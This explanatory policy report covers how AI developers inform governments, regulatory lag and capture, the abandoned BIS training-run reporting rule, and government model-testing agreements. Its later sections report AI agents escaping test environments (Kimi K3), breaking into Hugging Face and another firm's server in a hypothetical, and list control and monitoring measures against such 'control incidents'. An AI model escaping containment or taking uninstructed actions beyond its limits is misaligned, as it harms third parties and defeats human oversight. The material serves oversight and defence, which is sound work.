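# How frontier AI developers inform governments, and how standards are written from what they say

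## What developers know first, and how standards lag or are captured

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments and standards bodies judge what these companies do against standards, which are written requirements or methods, some binding and some voluntary. Drafting is slow, so whoever writes a standard needs to know both what the models can do today and what they will probably be able to do by the time it applies, and the companies hold much of that knowledge.

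Two failures familiar from older industries can follow. Standards can lag, taking effect long after the changes in technology they reflect. Or the industry can capture a standard, so that it serves the companies at the public's expense. The two are hard to fix together because the obvious remedy for lag, listening to developers earlier and more often, also gives them more chances to shape what the drafters believe.

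### What a developer knows before outsiders do

A developer decides when its next large training run will start and how much computing power to give it, so it knows both well ahead of anyone else. Once the model exists, staff test it and see results that nobody outside the company has seen. They may also use it for programming or research inside the company before any customer can, which is called internal deployment. The developer's researchers can extrapolate to the next model from better data than outside forecasters have, because they have watched a series of models improve and know about failed attempts that they never published.

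Developers have to disclose little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor had requested, found that the industry had not settled on transparency norms. It listed gaps in transparency about data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and effects after release.

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US standards body. Companies would submit models to it up to thirty days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. This would improve on current practice, in which companies grant early access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). (Nguyen and Tabassi formerly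 held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and at the US standards agency, NIST.) But outsiders would still see the model late, after the developer has trained it and perhaps spent some time testing and using it. A month might be long enough to find a dangerous capability, but it is hardly long enough to write a standard for it.

A developer's information can be present, planned or expected. Present information is about models that already exist, and includes test results, known faults and uses inside the company. Planned information is about decisions the company has already made, such as a training run scheduled for next spring. Expected information consists of forecasts, for example that next year's model will do a week of programming work unaided. Forward-looking information means plans, forecasts and results on unreleased models.

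Outsiders can check a developer's test results much more easily than its plans, and its plans much more easily than its forecasts. Someone with access to a model can rerun a test. A plan leaves traces in chip orders and electricity contracts, but the company can change its mind the next day without having lied. Outsiders can judge a forecast only by waiting, or by scoring the company's earlier forecasts if it wrote them down at the time. Unfortunately, the claims that are harder to check tend to be more useful to people drafting standards. If a standard will apply in three years, a good forecast would tell its drafters much more about the systems it will govern than this month's test results can.

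### Four kinds of standard

A statute is a legally binding law that a legislature passes, and changing it takes another vote. Statutes are usually general and leave the details to others. In the United States, federal agencies turn broad statutes into specific rules, which are also legally binding.

Agency guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or what it considers good practice. It generally creates no new legal duty, and an agency can revise it more easily than a rule. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance of this kind.

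A technical standard specifies in detail how to build, measure or document something. Committees of experts write it, and many of their members work for companies with a stake in the result. It stays voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. A code of practice sits between a statute and a technical standard. It describes concrete steps companies can take to meet duties that the statute states only in general terms.

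The more technical a text is, the more its drafters depend on people who have done the engineering. A legislature can require "adequate testing" without ever having seen a test, but a committee needs that experience to specify which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and which tools the model may use. Industry knowledge therefore matters most in the documents that voters and journalists are least likely to read.

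### Why rules trail the technology

Part of the delay comes from procedures that exist for good reasons. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally must publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets about AI, which included both proposed rules and requests for information. Most were short notes, but agencies still have to deal with them while the models keep changing.

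The measurements are also unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues point out that benchmarks saturate (once the best models reach the top score, the test can't separate them) and that the uncertainty in results often goes unreported. A certificate that describes a model on one date can be wrong after the next update. They would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than a model at one point in time.

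Thresholds become outdated in a similar way. Many rules apply only above a threshold, such as an amount of training computation, which drafters set with current systems in mind. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers prepare to replace the metric itself, not just adjust the number. The advice is sensible, but someone has to notice that the metric has stopped working, and developers will often be the first to know.

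*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, describes a more general difficulty behind these causes. Early in a technology's life, its course is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, firms, habits and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A regulator who waits for evidence therefore tends to get it when it is much less useful.

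The information half of Collingridge's dilemma looks somewhat different for frontier AI. In his account, nobody can foresee a technology's social consequences early on, including its inventor. With a frontier model, the developer's test results and plans already contain some of the knowledge that drafters lack, so disclosure could inform them earlier, without waiting for harm. But a developer may know that its model can find flaws in software and still have no idea what a million users will do with it, and a reporting duty can't supply information the company doesn't have.

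The California report similarly warns that early design choices, both technical and legal, are hard to reverse, with the history of the internet as its main example. It therefore concludes that governments should act early with measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure duties and systems for reporting harmful incidents. It also counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as legitimate evidence alongside observed harm. It is harder to say whether a forecast from a company with a stake in the outcome deserves the same standing, and that question leads to the other failure, the capture of standards.

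### How an industry captures its rules

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he treated the power of the state as a resource that industries compete to use, and claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and is the main beneficiary of it. He explained this by how easily each side can organise. A handful of producers each have a lot at stake in a rule, know the subject and can coordinate, while the many consumers each lose a little and hardly any of them will study the matter. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this step to Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise better than large ones. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

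*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. It treats AI as a prime example of all three. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to the people who have it, and those people have a stake in the outcome.

That last route is called "information capture". *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) described how US administrative law rewards participants for submitting too much information. Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter it, so parties err on the side of excess, and those with more resources can submit more. Later writers have widened the term to cover any capture that works through the regulator's dependence on the industry for facts and expertise. The wider sense includes withholding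 information, which seems the more natural worry when the subject is an unreleased model.

However, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars have alleged capture on very thin evidence. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator, because the regulator would in time come round to the railroads' view. Generations of writers have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it is evidence only that Olney, who had a stake in the matter, predicted it.

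Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of that industry. Their test follows from the definition. Anyone who claims capture should

1. state what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that someone could argue against;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
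3. show that the industry acted with the intention of bringing this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

This standard is demanding, and the work that proposes it acknowledges that it will miss some real cases. Evidence that a company profits from a rule, or had a motive to influence it, is not enough to show capture.

For the first step, Carpenter, writing later in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This works where a statute exists, but where companies and governments deal with each other through voluntary agreements, a critic has to define the public interest and defend that definition.

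Carpenter and Moss draw two further distinctions that are useful for AI. The first is between the capture Stigler worried about, in which industries seek regulation to keep competitors out, and corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement. They think most recent complaints are about corrosive capture. The second is between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule or a wholly new one, and weak capture, in which industry influence reduces a rule's benefit without cancelling it. A standard for frontier AI could therefore be weakly captured and still be worth having.

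### What seventeen interviews found

The most useful evidence on how AI companies influence policy comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They listed 15 mechanisms from the literature on capture, then asked experts which mattered in US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei conducted 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of those in Europe. One interview was with a group, so slightly more than 17 people took part. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose models.

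Interviewees saw the list, could add to it, and said which mechanisms were currently most relevant. The counts below are numbers of interviews.

| Mechanism | What the industry does | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frames the problems, priorities and measures that policymakers then adopt | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies, meets officials, speaks at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influences researchers, who influence policymakers | 10 |
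| Information management | Withholds, selects or distorts what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from officials' deference to prestige or technical standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences journalists and outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Funds campaigns, offers favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Stalls a committee or an agency | 1 |
| Information overload | Submits more than officials can digest | 1 |

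Private threats did not come up in any interview. The other five mechanisms each came up in three to six interviews: the revolving door of jobs between government and industry, shared group identity, personal networks, influence over private auditors and standards bodies, and public relations.

Agenda-setting includes much that looks harmless or even admirable. One interviewee worried that companies' own safety policies and the voluntary commitments they made at the White House in 2023 in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that such self-regulation can often be beneficial. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they produce the statistics and officials can only lose. On information management, an interviewee cited OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

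Information management came up in nine interviews and overload in one, which suggests that AI regulators typically have too little information, whereas the regulators Wagner described had too much. Tran and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments and found that, for comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. But counting citations cannot show which comments changed a rule, and it would miss a developer's unpublished test results. If companies do shape AI rules through information, public comments may not show it.

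Most of Wei's interviewees expected capture to produce weak regulation or none, and only three discussed rules being used against competitors. But most did not think US policy had been captured at that point, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had.

Several limits of the study justify this caution. The interviews record what informed people believed companies were doing. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting measure how widely experts noticed it, so a route that few people can see, such as a private conversation about an unreleased model, would get few mentions however much it mattered. The sample was not random, and the interviews predate any enforcement of general-purpose AI rules in the United States or Europe. When asked what AI regulation was for, the experts named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but beyond that there was no agreed public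 interest from which to measure a shift. The study therefore cannot get past the first step of the three-part test, and it was not designed to.

*Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) used data on 41 regulations and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration and found that interest groups in the same proceeding disagreed about whether it was captured, even when given a common definition. Groups that had lost were more likely to say that it was. This doesn't make Wei's interviewees wrong, but experts who wanted stricter AI rules in early 2024 had not been getting them, and may have been more inclined to see capture for that reason.

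A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, has the same difficulty. It draws on news articles about large AI events, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that it identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. News coverage can document that a company used a familiar tactic, but it rarely shows that the tactic changed a rule, which is the evidence Carpenter and Moss would want.

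### Why contact is not yet capture

Even so, regulators would be wrong to keep their distance from frontier AI developers. Wei and colleagues themselves call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what is happening. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the people able to test frontier models properly increasingly work in the private sector. Drafters who refuse to talk to them will write standards for outdated models, and those standards can fail the public as badly as ones shaped by industry influence.

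Wei's former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange had sent former senior officials with real expertise in cybercrime. They gave Congress a mix of helpful information and points that suited the company. Listeners cannot easily separate the two, and the speakers' expertise is what makes the self-serving points persuasive. More contact does not solve this, but an independent check may. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend "trust but verify", which means using what the industry knows and having someone else confirm the safety claims. This is feasible for present information, given access, but it is much less clear how anyone would verify plans and forecasts.

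Any channel between developers and the people who write standards can therefore be judged by four questions.

1. What information moves? Results on an existing model, a plan and a forecast are of use to different standards.
2. How early does it arrive? A report that comes with the release may help enforcement and still be too late for the drafters.
3. Who can check it? The answer may be a government laboratory, an outside auditor, a competitor, or nobody but the company that supplied it.
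4. What standard came of it? Without one, a channel may have informed officials but has not yet reduced the lag; with one, it becomes possible to ask whose interest the text serves and whether the industry's actions plausibly explain why.

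## The US rule on reporting planned training runs, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 required companies to tell the government about large training runs they were planning, as well as their test results.

### The duty in the executive order

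The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one (Federal Register, 2023). It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good, or could easily be made good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

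Companies had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are enough to run a copy) and how they protected those weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

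The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing, after which companies would report results based on those guidelines. Until then, companies would report whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The guidelines were meant to shape the reports, but the order included no step for sending the reports to NIST to improve the guidelines.

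A president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, issued a mandatory survey under the act. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share their safety test results. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news report carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, noted that the government might be the first to know when OpenAI began work on GPT-5.

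### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS then proposed replacing the one-off survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. The draft appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11 and was open for comment for a month. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres could count as companies, but the technical thresholds excluded almost all of these people and organisations.

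| What triggers a report | Executive order, 2023 (interim) | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | In one data centre, networked at over 100 Gbit/s, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Networked at over 300 Gbit/s, with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second |

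An operation here is a single addition or multiplication, so BIS specified that the combined multiply-and-add step common in AI training counts as two.

The change in the first row could matter a good deal. The order counted all the computation that went into a model, while the rule counted the computation in each run. If a developer trained a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each, the model would be over the order's threshold but arguably under the rule's. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but that doesn't settle whether to add the stages together. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the trade association complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that did not count.

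The reporting cycle had four steps.

1. On April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, the company emails BIS to identify any activity above the thresholds that it is carrying out or plans to begin in the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, which must cover the subjects in the order and may extend to anything else about safety, reliability or national security. The company has 30 days to answer.
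3. If the filing is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days, and can ask for more.
4. Once it has nothing further to report, the company says so for seven consecutive quarters, after which it can stop filing until it has a new activity.

BIS would treat everything it received as confidential under section 705 of the DPA, which forbids publishing or disclosing the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

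BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that responding would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. The range started at zero because, BIS said, all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. That threshold is sensible if the aim is to learn about the next generation of models.

### A run planned five months ahead

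Suppose that on July 1 a developer decides to start a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on December 1. Its first filing, an email that only has to identify the activity, is due on July 15 and covers plans up to January 15, so it must include the run. BIS has no deadline for sending its questions, but if it sends them on August 1, the answers are due on August 31. The developer files again on October 15, when the run is still a plan, and on January 15, when it is under way. BIS therefore learns of the run four and a half months before it starts and gets the details three months before.

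The notice could be shorter. If the developer decided on July 16 to start a run on December 16, the run would first appear in the October filing, only two months ahead. If the developer decided in late July to start a run in August, it would first appear after it had begun, or even finished. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calculated in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that a cluster exactly at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in 11 days. That assumes the cluster runs at its theoretical maximum speed, which real training does not reach, but even at a third of that speed the run would fit easily between two filings.

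A standards writer who could read the answers would learn that a company planned to train a model above the threshold and roughly when, how it protected its model weights, and how its existing models had performed in red-team tests. Filings from several companies would show how many of them planned to cross 10^26 operations in the next six months, which would help in deciding whether that threshold still identifies frontier models.

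Officials reading a report on a planned training run would not learn what the new model could do, because nobody can red-team a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer might well have a forecast of the model's capabilities, but the rule did not require developers to report forecasts or internal deployment after training. BIS could have asked about both under its general power to ask about safety. The rule also left "plans" undefined, which would have made it hard to hold a company to its plans.

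The drafter would also have needed access to the answers. BIS ran its industry surveys at the request of defence, homeland security and other agencies, so some sharing inside government was normal. But the rule did not provide for passing the answers to NIST or any other standards body. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended criteria for when BIS should share safety-critical information with others, and suggested that BIS might become a clearing house for it.

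### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The legal case for the rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need the stronger ones. It said the government therefore had to know whether enough companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work, and whether adversaries could turn them into weapons.

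Opponents thought the rule stretched a wartime law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called the rule an abuse of Korean War-era authority and asked BIS to withdraw it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, contrasted the DPA's defence purpose with the order's concern about broader social harms such as discrimination and lost jobs.

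The main reply to objections to the order is that it used one of the milder powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA). Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and give them priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Biden relied instead on Title VII, which includes the power to gather information, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in Lawfare in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Rozenshtein was writing after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, and he distinguished that demand from a reporting duty. He argued that Biden's precedent makes it harder to claim that the DPA doesn't apply to AI at all, but doesn't make every demand lawful.

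BIS seems to have had the stronger argument about a survey, judging by the wording of the Act. But quarterly reports with no end date are harder to describe as an industry study. BIS answered that a fast-moving industry needs continuous assessment, which would also justify permanent reporting from many other industries.

The choice of law also affected the purpose of the reports, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to tie each question to national defence. BIS described using the answers to make decisions about stimulating development, investing in defences and buying safe products. It said in a press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that the technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule did not specify those standards or who would write them.

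### Compute as the trigger

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows how much compute a run will use before training starts. A duty to give advance notice can't depend on what a model can do, since nobody has measured that yet. Developers can also count operations without agreeing on what makes a capability dangerous, and a high threshold spares small companies from reporting. BIS relied on this last point when it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small firms.

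Compute is only loosely related to what the government wanted to know. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the rule, noted that better algorithms were letting models do more with less computation. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models, including some that met the order's definition of dual use. The order required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, but lower thresholds would also cover more models that pose little risk. The Institute suggested lowering the cluster threshold as well, to 10^19 operations per second, because a cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in roughly a quarter of a year.

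How to calculate compute was disputed. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, said that methods differed and asked BIS to adopt principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A single method would have made filings comparable, but companies just above or below the reporting threshold would have helped decide how to measure their own compute, so BIS would have needed its own experts to check the method.

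Compute is a reasonable trigger for asking developers questions but a poor measure of danger. The proposed rule mostly used it as a trigger and relied on the follow-up questions for substantive information. This approach would still miss models below the threshold and could miss unexpected capabilities in models above it. The Institute wanted companies to report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovery, and IAPS also wanted reports outside the quarterly schedule.

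### Trade secrets, frequency and checking

In a filing, a company would have told BIS when it planned its next large run and how it secured its weights, information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would want. The rule had companies submit filings by email. SIIA objected that if a company sent an encrypted attachment and then its password to the same inbox, anyone who broke into that inbox would have both. Both trade associations also wanted BIS to state that the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records, would not apply. BIS could cite section 705's ban on disclosure, but the ban would not prevent theft, and BIS itself had asked for advice on storage. The security objection was sound, and the problem was fairly easy to fix.

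The two associations also said that 333 hours a year was far too low an estimate, and they wanted filings every six or twelve months. CCIA wanted 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. Less frequent filing would have greatly reduced the advance notice of training runs. When companies file quarterly and each filing covers runs planned for the next six months, a run planned at least six months ahead is reported between three and six months before it starts. Half-yearly filing could reduce that notice to almost nothing, and yearly filing with the same six-month window would give no advance notice of runs starting in the second half of the year.

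SIIA's comments suggest that the first survey had asked about benchmarks, dangerous-capability tests, outside evaluators and a possible "pause" in development or deployment. SIIA wanted less emphasis on pauses and more on whether a company had suitable safeguards, and it argued that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to judge whether a model is fit for release. It also warned, correctly, that benchmarks are imperfect and can be gamed. The comments mix expertise with self-interest, as Wei's congressional staffer had described, and BIS would have had to separate the two while depending on the same companies for its data.

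Most proposals for checking the filings came from groups outside industry. The Future of Life Institute wanted the raw results of red-team tests because averages can hide the worst cases. In its hypothetical example, 100 biologists get an average of 10 per cent more help towards a weapon from a model, but ten of them get 20 per cent more. It also proposed a confidential channel for company employees and a register of large collections of chips, which BIS could compare with companies' reports. IAPS also wanted a voluntary channel for staff. The DPA allows inspections and sworn testimony, but the draft rule set up no routine for using either.

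### The end of the order

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule was still a draft in November 2024, according to AGORA's policy database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS does not appear to have issued a final version since, so the quarterly filings never began.

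BIS wrote in the September draft that it had gathered information through the January survey, and it referred to companies that had completed the survey. It did not say how many companies had done so or what they had reported, and the confidentiality rules make it unlikely that outsiders will find out. No public standard is known to have come from the responses.

This outcome would be hard to call regulatory capture. The two trade associations had asked for a lighter rule, and both said they supported its aims. The new president opposed his predecessor's order, which is enough to explain why it ended. Proving capture would take evidence that developers caused the decision.

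The rescission did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it to require reports again. Congress has to keep renewing the Act, however, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September 2026. The EU and several US states have since developed notification and reporting duties, and proposals from 2026 would bring back quarterly reports. The federal government's next attempt, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, relied on companies to take part voluntarily.

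## Testing agreements with the US and UK government institutes

In August 2024, about two weeks before BIS published its draft rule, the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of NIST, reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. BIS never put its rule into force, but the testing agreements continued after Biden's order ended, and three more developers signed agreements in 2026. The agreements let officials experiment on a working model, which they could not do with only a notice of a planned training run.

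The unit has since changed its name twice. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that it kept testing models, although many had expected it to drop safety work and help speed up AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then, the Trump administration had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

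### From signature to report

A testing agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what two parties intend to do and is usually not legally binding. CAISI renegotiated its first agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy programme. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda.

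Under these agreements, developers give CAISI access to models before public release, and CAISI can keep testing them afterward, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement gives no minimum period between access and release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

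If a model refuses every request to write an attack on a piece of software, testers who have only the release version can't tell whether it lacks the skill or has learned to decline. If they also have a version without safeguards, they can measure the skill directly, then try to get past the release version's refusals. The measured skill helps standards drafters decide which models need safeguards, and the attempts to get past the refusals show how strong those safeguards have to be.

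Evaluators from other parts of government may join the tests. They give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Classified testing is probably the most useful thing a government tester can add, because a question about weapons design may itself be secret, and a company's staff may have no lawful way to ask it.

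The developer can use the results to improve its product, though it doesn't have to. Officials use them to understand what the models can do and how American companies compare with foreign ones. NIST did not promise to publish the results. It said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. That total seems to include tests done after release, so it doesn't show how often the government saw a model before the public did.

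Officials can trust this information more than the filings BIS wanted, because government staff run the tests themselves. But they still depend on the developer to supply a version close to the one it will sell and to tell them about later changes. They also learn little about what the company will train next year.

### The British institute and the Kimi K3 assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with much more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on November 8, 2026. That would put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. Despite its larger budget, UK AISI also needs developers' consent to see their unreleased models, because no British statute requires companies to submit them.

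In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can carry out cyberattacks. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, quoted its main finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations" (Khanna, 2026). An attempt can fail, so this finding concerns the safeguards more than the model's skill. It is still useful to anyone drafting rules, because it means a business using Kimi K3 can't count on the model to refuse.

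Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. The institutes needed no agreement with Moonshot to test it, but a government that finds a serious problem in such a model after release cannot recall the copies. Khanna added that in August, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment during an outside party's performance tests and reached the open internet.

The published evaluations that came up in American politics in 2026 were mostly of this kind. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI's public work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. A confidentiality promise to an American developer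 doesn't prevent publication of a report on a Chinese one. As a result, people who write standards are least likely to read the tests from which they could learn the most about the next generation of American models.

### How testing experience became the October 2026 practices

Car safety offers a simple model of how tests can lead to standards. As the Associated Press describes it, the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national safety standards. CAISSI does the testing, but it can't prescribe anything. Its test results can influence standards through voluntary guidance, and the clearest example so far is a document of October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the federal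 agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure.)

The work began with the Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that NIST add AI incidents to the government's existing methods for handling computer emergencies. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on the subject. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In July OpenAI was testing agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves, such as running programs or sending messages. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had been involved in break-ins during tests.

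The practices appeared about three months after the Hugging Face attack, five months after the workshop and fifteen months after the Action Plan. That is quick for a government document. The summer's incidents made the subject much harder to postpone, but they weren't the only reason for the speed. The agencies had a head start because the workshop came before the incidents, and a voluntary text doesn't have to go through the procedure for a binding rule.

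NIST said the practices drew on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CISA said the guidance was aimed particularly at unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers give CAISSI such models under the testing agreements, so the centre has to contain them too, and the guidance applies to its own work. One practice is to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which probably reflects experience with more than chatbots. But most test results stay confidential, so outsiders can't trace individual practices to specific tests.

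### What the practices define

The central term, "SI control incident", means an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it.

For example, a company might tell an agent to break into a practice server, and the agent might find a badly configured connection and break into another firm's server too. This is a control incident because nobody told the agent to leave the practice server. The other firm, as the target, has also suffered a cybersecurity incident. If the company's network gateway had caught the agent on its way out, that would have been a near-miss. But if the agent had obeyed hostile instructions hidden on a web page, the agencies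 would treat its action as instructed and would not call it the primary cause of a control incident. Control incidents also include events without hacking, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment.

The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies advise |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access their task needs; use outside auditors; assess the risk before starting training runs (one assessment can cover several) |
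| Detect | Monitor activity; secure the monitors | Plant decoys that only an escaped agent would touch; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | Collect evidence; shut down unwanted activity | Save the model's weights and logs; pause similar agents; cancel passwords the agent obtained |
| Recover | Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
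| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA; publish where appropriate |

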